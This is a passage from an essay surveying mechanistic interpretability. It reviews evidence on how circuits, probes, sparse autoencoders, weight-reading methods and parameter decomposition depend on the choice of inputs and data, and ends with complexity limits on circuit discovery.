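Wu and colleagues also compared circuits across sentence templates for the same task. In GPT-2, the circuits for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects fell into two groups that shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

But circuits that look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model repeats a sequence of arbitrary tokens. They built prompts from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. From these differences alone, a researcher might have concluded that the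 models process rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the others. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that relied on separate components, and the tests detected it. The researchers didn't look for specialisation inside individual components, so a subtler difference between rare and common tokens remains possible.

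The lack of shared connections that Wu and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues provide more convincing evidence because they ran each circuit on the other version's prompts and reported failures. Their results may well be compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed only which tokens appeared, whereas Rai and colleagues changed how the problem was arranged.

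Testing a circuit only on its own task can also make it look more specific than it is. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type, which is normally taken as good evidence for a circuit. But removing the circuit for a different task did nearly as much damage. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the method used to find the circuits.

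These components resemble the 1,560 transistors that every game needs. They look like an addition circuit to a researcher who studies only addition. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on one example also mattered on at least half of the examples.

### How cheaply researchers can find these failures

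As with the BERT neurons, researchers found these failures by running more tests, which supports the optimists. In the example of the 100 prompts, the researcher already has 100 separate effects. Plotting them would show one cluster at 10 and another at −2, and reading the prompts in each cluster might reveal how the two groups differ.

Newer methods make such checks routine. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) extracts a circuit from a single run on a single prompt. When the task is to choose between two names, the circuits cluster clearly by how the prompt is arranged, and the clusters correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. Rai and colleagues group examples by which connections matter on each one, before looking for any circuit. They told the method how many groups to form, but not which version of the task each example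 came from. The method largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither version's circuit had worked on the other version. For the remaining pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

Some of the instability also comes from the search methods and may shrink as those methods improve. Wu and colleagues introduce a way of scoring connections that gives equally or more consistent circuits when they draw new prompts from the same source.

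Simple checks take little computation. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, so removing each one separately on 1,000 prompts would take at most about 1.2 million runs. Because one component can compensate for the removal of another, a careful researcher would also want to remove them in pairs, which raises the maximum to about 700 million runs. Researchers therefore often rely on approximations that score every component at once, but then they also have to choose an approximation. Li and Subramani used two, and the circuits the two methods produced for the same task overlapped less than the circuits one of the methods produced for two different tasks.

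Easy checks also help only if researchers run them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of inputs, like the result of an opinion poll, and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain the estimate is. Researchers could change this habit quickly.

As with recordings, none of these checks makes up for missing inputs. If all 100 of the researcher's prompts had been the kind that needs the component, every effect would have been 10, and the plot would have shown a single cluster, with no sign that the component does harm on other prompts.

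## Whether learned dictionaries remove the choice of concepts

Jonas and Kording could have searched the 6502 for adders only if they had already known that processors contain them. Researchers who study artificial networks have the same difficulty with any method that needs a list of concepts in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their own list from the network's activations, but somebody still has to choose the inputs that produce those activations.

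### Methods that start from a list

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a labelled concept from activations. To build one for "dog", a researcher collects images with and without dogs, runs them through the network, and records the activations h₁ to hₙ at one layer. Training then finds weights w₁ to wₙ for which the total

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

is high for images with dogs and low for the others. If the probe also works on new images, the layer contains information about dogs, though the network may not use it.

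A concept vector is usually the same list of weights, treated as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can move an activation slightly in the "dog" direction and see whether the network's score for a category such as "kennel" goes up.

Network Dissection starts from a neuron and looks for a concept that fits it. It needs images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. For each neuron, it marks the places where the neuron is most active and compares them with the outlines for every concept. A concept's score is the area covered by both, divided by the area covered by either. If the neuron's region covers 100 pixels, the outlines of pool tables cover 200, and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 60/240, or 0.25. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

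None of these methods can identify a concept that nobody has labelled. Network Dissection could not have discovered the high-low frequency detectors that surprised Olah's team. It would probably have labelled them as some object that often appears against a blurred background, or left them unlabelled.

### How the labelled images change the explanation

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It does so twice, once with 19,733 labelled images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of the 123 neurons very different labels depending on the collection. The table shows five of the 123 neurons, with their scores.

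| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

The first two pairs of labels are compatible, but the others are not. Neuron 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses, since many neurons respond to more than one concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that a neuron's label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other. Both labels in a pair could also be wrong. Washers and bicycles both contain large circles, so neuron 384 may respond to round shapes. This is only a guess, but a list of objects and their parts would not include round shapes as a candidate label.

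The concept vectors also differed. For each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the images, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed one vector from each collection. On average, the two vectors for a concept were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.1. Yet the vectors detected their concepts fairly well in the images used to compute them. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

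A low similarity doesn't show that either vector is wrong. If x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout a dataset, a probe for x₁ can use x₁, x₂ or any mixture of them and score perfectly with any of these. So a researcher with one set of labelled dog images has found a direction that works for those images, but it may not be the direction the network uses for dogs in general.

Explanations of the network's decisions changed too. The concepts that best accounted for the prediction "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but this doesn't help with concepts that are missing from the labels.

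### How a sparse autoencoder learns its own list

An SAE needs no labels. It takes an activation vector x, which is the list of values at one layer for one input, and converts it into values z₁ to z_M for its M latents, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the latents' directions d₁ to d_M in those amounts:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a dataset:

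‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_M|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the SAE for using many latents at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values. Both are based on the idea that a large body of text covers many concepts, but any one sentence contains only a few.

A researcher can train an SAE without specifying concepts such as dogs, which is an advance on probes. The researcher still chooses the dataset, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the number of latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that researchers set the number of latents without knowing how many features the network has.

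### Why rare features get little room

An SAE is trained to minimise an average loss, so the benefit of representing a feature depends on how often the feature occurs, not on how much it matters to the people using the model. Suppose that leaving out a feature adds a squared error of 1 whenever the feature appears. Leaving out a feature that appears in one activation in a hundred then adds 0.01 to the average, while leaving out one that appears in one in a million adds 0.000001. A spare latent therefore reduces the loss 10,000 times as much if it represents the common feature. Even if the rare feature caused 1,000 times as much error when it appeared, leaving it out would add only 0.001, a tenth as much as leaving out the common one.

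Features that always appear together are also hard to separate. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a single latent for both can rebuild the activations perfectly. It also has a smaller penalty than two latents, so training favours merging them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. To separate them, the SAE needs some inputs in which one feature appears without the other.

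A 2024 experiment shows how much an SAE's training data can matter. Researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model with about 0.5 billion parameters. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and learned from 400 million tokens. One learned from the Pile, used here as general web text, and the other from conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers then computed a direction tied to refusal by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. When they tried to rebuild this direction from each SAE's latents, they needed more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

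This problem was hard to detect from the usual measure of quality, the share of variance in the activations that an SAE explains. On chat text, that share was 81% for the chat SAE and 75% for the web-text SAE. The researchers think the web-text SAE lacked a good refusal latent because harmful instructions are much rarer in web text than in chats, as one would expect from the averaging argument.

The experiment used one small model and one SAE per dataset, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap. The researchers also noticed the gap only because they already had a refusal direction to compare with, which they had computed from labelled instructions. If nobody had thought of refusal, the web-text SAE would have looked only slightly worse than the other.

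### Using a dictionary on new kinds of text

Later work on larger models found that SAEs can transfer surprisingly well from base models to their chat versions. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on six base models, which are language models before the extra training that turns them into chatbots. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the SAEs were trained on 2 billion tokens of general text. When the same SAEs were applied to the chat versions as those models processed chats, the share of variance they failed to explain rose by only about 7% to 9%. It hardly rose for the Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in those models' original training data.

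This is consistent with the 2024 experiment, since both studies found that an SAE can reconstruct chat activations well on average while representing refusal poorly. Galichin and colleagues also tried to rebuild a refusal direction, in Gemma-2-2B. They used the 64 latents that were most active on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, which left 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. Latents chosen in a better way might have explained more.

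Latents can also behave differently when the model changes. Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions on identical text and looked at the tokens where their activations differed most, roughly 13% to 17% of the total. Of the latents active in either version on these tokens, 10% to 50% were active in both. A description that fits a latent in the base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model, even with the same dictionary.

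*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE latents that track answerability, meaning whether the model identifies a question as answerable, still do so in new domains. Within a domain, probes did better than the latents. In new domains, the latents ranged from almost random to better than the probes. The good cases suggest that learning without labels sometimes finds a more general concept than a set of labelled examples does. But a researcher can't tell whether a latent will generalise to a new domain without testing it there.

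Theory offers some support for expecting trouble with unfamiliar data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the best possible dictionary for a dataset must satisfy. For example, it can't contain a latent that turns on only while a particular other latent is active, because a different arrangement would score better. Real SAEs meet such conditions on their training data, but increasingly fail them as the test data becomes less similar to it.

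### Different dictionaries from the same data

If SAEs were finding the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two were at least 0.7 similar in both what activates them and what they contribute to the reconstruction. The shared fraction was 42% for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents per SAE, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000.

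Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one of them. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to be shared, so chance has the most influence on whether an SAE finds rare features, which already count for little in an average. Some unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to the abbreviated names of countries in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart in the other SAE responded to something unrelated.

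These comparisons may even overstate how well the SAEs' latents match. Paulo and Belrose trained both SAEs on the same data in the same order, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a shared order probably makes latents easier to match.

Changing the training dataset seems to affect which latents are learned more than changing the seed does. In a small study of GPT-2, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that 55% to 83% of latents matched across seeds, depending mostly on the size of the dictionary, but only 6% to 29% matched across datasets. The 6% comes from comparing web text with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, so it is an extreme case. The study also used a looser way of matching latents than Paulo and Belrose did, so its percentages are not comparable with theirs.

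Disagreement between seeds may be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues that many unstable latents are different ways of describing the same subspace. To show that this could happen, it constructs artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty point in unrelated directions, and SAEs recover these almost perfectly whatever the seed. The other 20 lie in a single plane, which each SAE represents with different latents. If real networks are like this, SAEs trained with different seeds find the same subspaces but different latents within them. That would reassure researchers who study groups of latents more than those who interpret single latents.

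Training on more data also improves agreement between SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is very weak evidence that another researcher would get the same latents.

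Changing the training method can also improve agreement across seeds. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, did this on two fairly small language models by tying the direction that activates each latent to the direction it contributes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show that two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still use different latents for the same activation. They prove that both dictionaries and latents will nearly agree if the reconstruction is accurate, the data cover the activations densely, latents that are active together are distinct enough, and latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

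Like the guarantee from Yan and colleagues, this one holds only for the distribution that the data came from. At best, everyone who used web text would get the same web-text dictionary. Choosing seeds is easier than choosing datasets, because a researcher can try nine seeds without knowing what might be missing, but would need to know something about what the first dataset lacked to pick the right nine datasets.

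### Wider dictionaries and mixed data

One natural reply is that the SAE simply needs more latents, so that rare features also get a place. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give this reply a mathematical form. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of underlying features. Under some conditions on the data, they prove that SAEs recover the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. An SAE with m latents is guaranteed to recover a feature of frequency p if

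p ≥ C × T(m)

Here T(m) is the combined frequency of all features after the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m.

Suppose that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i². Then T(m) is proportional to about 1/m, and the guarantee covers roughly the first √(m/C) features. An eightfold increase in latents, from 16,384 to 131,072, would multiply the number of guaranteed features by only about 2.8. The guarantee is a lower limit, and SAEs recovered a much larger share of features in the researchers' simulations.

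They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in an SAE with 4,096 latents had counterparts in every one of five larger SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched. For comparison, principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data varies most, gave matches of at most 15%, usually close to zero.

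This is probably the best evidence that SAEs find something more than quirks of their training data. The overlap is higher than in the GPT-2 study, perhaps because the collections were more alike or because embedding models differ from GPT-2. But the theory also partly supports the sceptics, because features enter the dictionary in order of their frequency *in the training data*. A feature that is common in chats and rare on the web comes early in a dictionary trained on chats and late in one trained on web text. The proof also assumes that no two features always appear together. If two features did, a wider dictionary couldn't separate them.

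Mixing datasets addresses the frequency problem more directly. Suppose a feature appears in one of every 50 chat activations and never in web text. If chats make up a tenth of the training data, the feature appears in one of every 500 activations, which may be enough for the dictionary to learn a latent for it. Mixing is easy and likely to work, but someone has to think of including chats.

Ghosh and colleagues tried varying the data without anyone having to name a missing topic. They repeatedly selected activations from a stream, choosing those least like the ones already selected. A language model could describe the resulting latents more accurately in 79% of comparisons with random selection, though reconstruction was worse. The method gives unusual activations more weight, but only if the stream contains them.

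### Finding concepts and ruling them out

SAEs have performed poorly on several practical tests. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than probes trained directly on the network's activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, that such tests miss what SAEs are good at, because SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. The tests start with a concept that has already been specified, which should favor a probe because it uses the original activations, while the SAE's reconstruction loses some information.

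In one earlier study, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on news headlines, selected the latents that predicted how many readers a headline attracted, and only then asked what those latents meant. In another, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as the model had finished the first line, which suggested that the model was planning the rhyme in advance. Follow-up interventions supported this interpretation.

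An unreliable latent does limited harm in this kind of work. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, the researcher can label headlines for protests and test the claim without the SAE. The test result doesn't depend on the latent, so it doesn't matter that an SAE trained with another seed might not have produced it.

The argument is convincing for concepts that an SAE finds, but it doesn't help with concepts the SAE misses. A network might represent lying even if an SAE trained on it has no latent for lying. The feature could be too rare in the training data or merged with another one, or its latent could appear only in SAEs trained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose quote an earlier hope that SAEs would list all the features in a model, which might let researchers confirm that "a model will never lie". Their results, together with the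 effects of changing the dataset, make it doubtful that one dictionary could support such a claim.

Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a narrow sense, for a concept that the researcher could not have named in advance as the answer to the research question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Someone might know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on headlines. The examples therefore show that SAEs can pick the relevant concept out of a huge number of ordinary ones, but they are weaker evidence about features that people have no word for.

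### Who names a latent

An SAE produces directions, and a person or a model has to describe what each one means. Usually a language model does this from example texts, as it did for latents 4081 and 7223. The researcher chooses where the texts come from, and the description can depend on that choice.

In the 2024 experiment, the researchers named the latents of both SAEs based on chat text. In the SAE trained on web text, the second most important latent for the refusal direction seemed to respond to line breaks, often in chemistry-related text. Examples from the Pile, that SAE's training data, might have suggested a different name.

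Sometimes a fixed list of concepts returns when researchers name the latents. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE on CLIP, the model that matches images to text, without labels. It then names each latent from a large vocabulary, using CLIP's own representations of the words. A latent for something outside the vocabulary can only receive an unsuitable name or none. Network Dissection has the same limitation, but it matters less here because the SAE learns the direction before anyone names it. If the name is wrong, a researcher can return to the same latent with new examples or a longer vocabulary. This isn't possible with a probe, which finds directions only for concepts that someone chose beforehand.

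## Whether weights can be read without any inputs

All of the methods so far involve running the network. But a network's weights determine its output for every possible input, including inputs nobody has thought of. If researchers could learn what a network does from its weights alone, they would not have to choose inputs. The main obstacle is that, as Olah points out, a weight means little until researchers know what it connects.

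### A network that does clock arithmetic

Reading weights has worked best in small networks with simple tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind most language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. The numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network trained on 30% of them and eventually got nearly all of the others right.

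It does this by turning numbers into angles:

1. The network converts the two numbers, a and b, into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.
2. It combines these values to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged.
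3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the results for several values of k and gives the answer with the highest total.

This network mainly used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Using several widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. For 60 + 70, the correct answer of 17 scores 1 for each k, or 5 in total if all five count equally. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 25 would score 0.998, which is almost as high. With all five, it scores only 1.4.

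Nanda and colleagues got part of this explanation from the weights alone. The weights that convert each number into activations contained significant waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The weights from the neurons to the answers reduced almost entirely to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The researchers then ran the network to check the middle steps. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

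There are few enough pairs to run them all, so no untested pair can overturn this explanation. For the same reason, we can learn little about larger models from this example. Someone who can run every input can find out what the network does without reading its weights, and needs the weights only to find out how the network does it.

The researchers also had to know to apply a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a pattern into waves. The first set of weights is a table of 14,464 numbers, and the waves in it are visible only after that transform. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms are specific to this task. Even on modular addition, transformers learn one of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza, according to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024). *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a similar limit in large language models,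 where the methods fast enough to find circuits generally can't find one for an algorithm that nobody has specified in advance.

### Proofs that cover every input

A researcher who understands a network's mechanism may be able to prove what it does without running every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copy whatever they attend to.

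Each proof consists of a program that computes a score from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that the score never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The simplest program runs the network on every sequence. A faster one relies on the way these networks blend the numbers they attend to. Because of this blending, a network that is right on all the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them. Even faster programs don't need to check all of these simpler sequences.

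| What the proof checks | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Fewer combinations, with a trick for tighter bounds | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Fewer combinations, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they examine parts of the network separately and assume the worst about how those parts combine. Suppose two parts of a network both add to the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. On an input with some property y between 0 and 10, the first part adds y and the second adds 10 − y, so the lead is always 10. Each part can add as little as 0, so a proof that examines them separately can guarantee only a lead of 0. The trick in the table moves the predictable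 portion of one part into the calculation for the other. Here that would recover the full lead of 10, but it requires knowing that both parts depend on y.

Without such knowledge, a proof has to allow for small errors adding up. Suppose that 100 parts each contribute an unexplained error of plus or minus 0.1. If the signs are random, the total error is typically about 1, but a proof has to allow for 10. If the correct answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof can't show it. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error for the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors don't accumulate.

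Unlike the other methods, these proofs give the optimists a guarantee that stays valid even if the researchers misunderstood the network. Gross and colleagues could have formed their explanation of the networks in any way, including from badly chosen examples. A wrong explanation could only have weakened the guarantee, because the mathematical argument holds for any weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods.

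Someone still has to say what counts as a correct answer and how often each input occurs. "Output the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has an equivalent definition of good advice. Gross and colleagues counted every sequence equally, so their guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on about 790,000 sequences, which could be the ones people use most. Their networks are also very simple, with one attention head and none of the neuron layers that make up much of a language model.

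### Networks designed to be readable

Much of the difficulty of reading weights without inputs comes from the nonlinear steps between layers, such as clipping negative values to zero. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that instead multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. Each output is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the coefficient for each pair can be calculated from the weights.

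The researchers rewrite this sum as weighted squares, using a standard method from linear algebra. For a unit that outputs x₁ times x₂, the result is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The two sides are equal for every input. A researcher whose dataset always had x₂ = 1 would see only that the output followed x₁, but the formula shows that the output depends on both x₁ and x₂.

Pearce and colleagues first applied this to networks that recognise handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the largest squares corresponded to strokes such as the horizontal bar at the top. Some networks had also learned to rely on pixels near the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of the pictures. Using only the weights, the researchers designed faint patterns for these pixels that made a network misread digits. Ordinary test images would probably not have revealed this weakness, because they rarely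 use those pixels.

In another test, the network had to detect whether a picture closely resembled a hidden target image or its negative. Researchers had earlier solved this puzzle for a conventional network, but they needed the dataset and a hint about what to look for. Pearce and colleagues recovered the target from weights alone, but their method doesn't work on that conventional network, so they first had to train a bilinear network on the same task.

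In deeper networks, the method depends on data again. It requires a researcher to pick an output direction to explain. In a digit classifier, the ten digits provide these directions, but inside a language model, Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn from a dataset. They studied a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories and found a circuit that makes "bad" positive when it follows "not". They could read from the weights how the SAE's features combined, but the circuit could not include a feature missing from the SAE. They also named the features based on the text that activated them most.

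Pearce and colleagues describe a version that needs no output directions and demonstrate it on a digit classifier. Any such reading gets harder with more layers. One layer multiplies inputs in pairs, a second can multiply those products in pairs, and after six layers a single term can involve 64 inputs. They avoid this by explaining one layer at a time, which requires knowing what that layer's inputs and outputs mean.

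### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks. It splits the weights into a sum of simpler pieces, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that was too computationally demanding for all but very small networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it less demanding by using pieces that each read from one direction in the activations and write to one other direction. They tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

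The method counts a piece as unimportant for an input if removing it leaves the output nearly unchanged. This must hold for full or partial removal, and for any combination of unimportant pieces. Without this rule, a decomposition could use a separate piece for each training text, which reproduces the network's output on that text only. It would fit the training data perfectly but reveal nothing about new text. The rule prevents this because leaving in some of the pieces for other texts would ruin the output.

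Data still affects how to divide the weights of the unit that adds x₁ and x₂. Its weights are (1, 1) in all three cases below, and they can be kept as a single piece or split into (1, 0) and (0, 1). If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, the single piece is better, because every example would need both halves of the split. If at least one of them is zero in every example, each example needs only one half, and the newest version of the method prefers the split because it also penalises pieces for being used often. If x₂ is always zero, the weight on x₂ can go in either piece without affecting the output.

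In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this newest version to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained on part of the Pile. To enforce the rule about removing pieces, they searched for the combinations of removals that did the most damage. They allowed for 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text.

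Many of the pieces have a recognisable role. One responds to forms of the verb "to be", and another to the word "it". Two others together direct attention to the previous few tokens across several attention heads, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would see only part of the mechanism. When the researchers allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the dictionaries they used for comparison grew almost in proportion to the space available. This suggests that the number of pieces depends more on the model than on the researchers' settings.

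Data enters at several stages, however:

| Stage | What the researchers take from data |
|---|---|
| Training the pieces | Four of the five quantities that training minimises depend on the model's behaviour on text from the Pile |
| Counting pieces as in use | A piece's average importance on text must exceed one in a million |
| Measuring how pieces interact in the weights | The usual sign of each piece's activation on text where it matters |
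| Naming pieces | Examples of text on which they matter |

A piece that was essential for only one token in two million would fall below the threshold in the second row. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model using only a narrow kind of text could save computation, but acknowledge that this would not find all its pieces. The same limitation presumably applies to text missing from the Pile. Pieces can also be mislabeled. The automatic labels for two pieces seem to have missed that those pieces respond mainly to a position near the start of the text.

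The decomposition is also far from complete. When the unimportant pieces were wholly or partly removed, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training. The rule about removing pieces held up moderately well against a short search for damaging combinations, but a search 16 times as long found sets of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is necessary, or even desirable, but they aren't sure how much is enough. Until that is clearer, it seems risky to assume that a piece unimportant on the Pile will be unimportant on other text.

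### Why understanding every weight may not be enough

Some questions about a network remain hard even when researchers understand every weight. For example, a network can encode a logical formula. Suppose its inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 1 for true or 0 for false. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0. Two such units can check two statements:

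- ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) is 1 if "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" is false, and 0 if it is true.
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) is 1 if "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is false, and 0 if it is true.

A final unit computes ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the values of the first two units. It outputs 1 only if both statements are true. With the input (0, 0, 1), the first statement is false and the output is 0. With (1, 0, 0), both are true and the output is 1. If inputs can also be fractions, subtracting x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x inside the final unit prevents fractions from producing an output of 1, because this quantity is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

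The same method gives a network for any formula of this type, however many variables and statements it has. Asking whether any input makes the network output 1 is the same as asking whether the statements can all be true together. That question is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the corresponding question about ReLU networks is also NP-complete.

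Each unit in this network checks one statement, which anybody can read from the weights. It is harder to work out which inputs, if any, satisfy all the statements together. If a formula has 50 variables and is true for only one combination of their values, the network outputs 0 for all but one of about 10¹⁵ inputs. A million random inputs would have about a one in a billion chance of including that one. Reading the weights would provide the list of statements but would not show whether such an input exists.

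Finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour can be hard for a similar reason. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever at least one of its five units is active. A researcher wants to keep as few units as possible without changing the output on six test inputs.

| Unit | Inputs on which it is active |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 1 |
| E | 6 |

A researcher who begins with C, the most active unit, could add D and E to cover the other two inputs. All three are then necessary, since removing any of them changes an output. But A and B alone would cover the same inputs. Removing units one at a time, and restoring any that matter, is an easy way to find a circuit with no removable parts, whereas finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found in a 2025 paper on the complexity of circuit discovery that many such problems are intractable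 in the worst case, though some more modest ones are not.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows only quadratically with both the number of places it examines in the model and the number of values at each place. This is consistent with the worst-case results, because a method can be that fast if it finds a useful circuit without guaranteeing the smallest one in every case.

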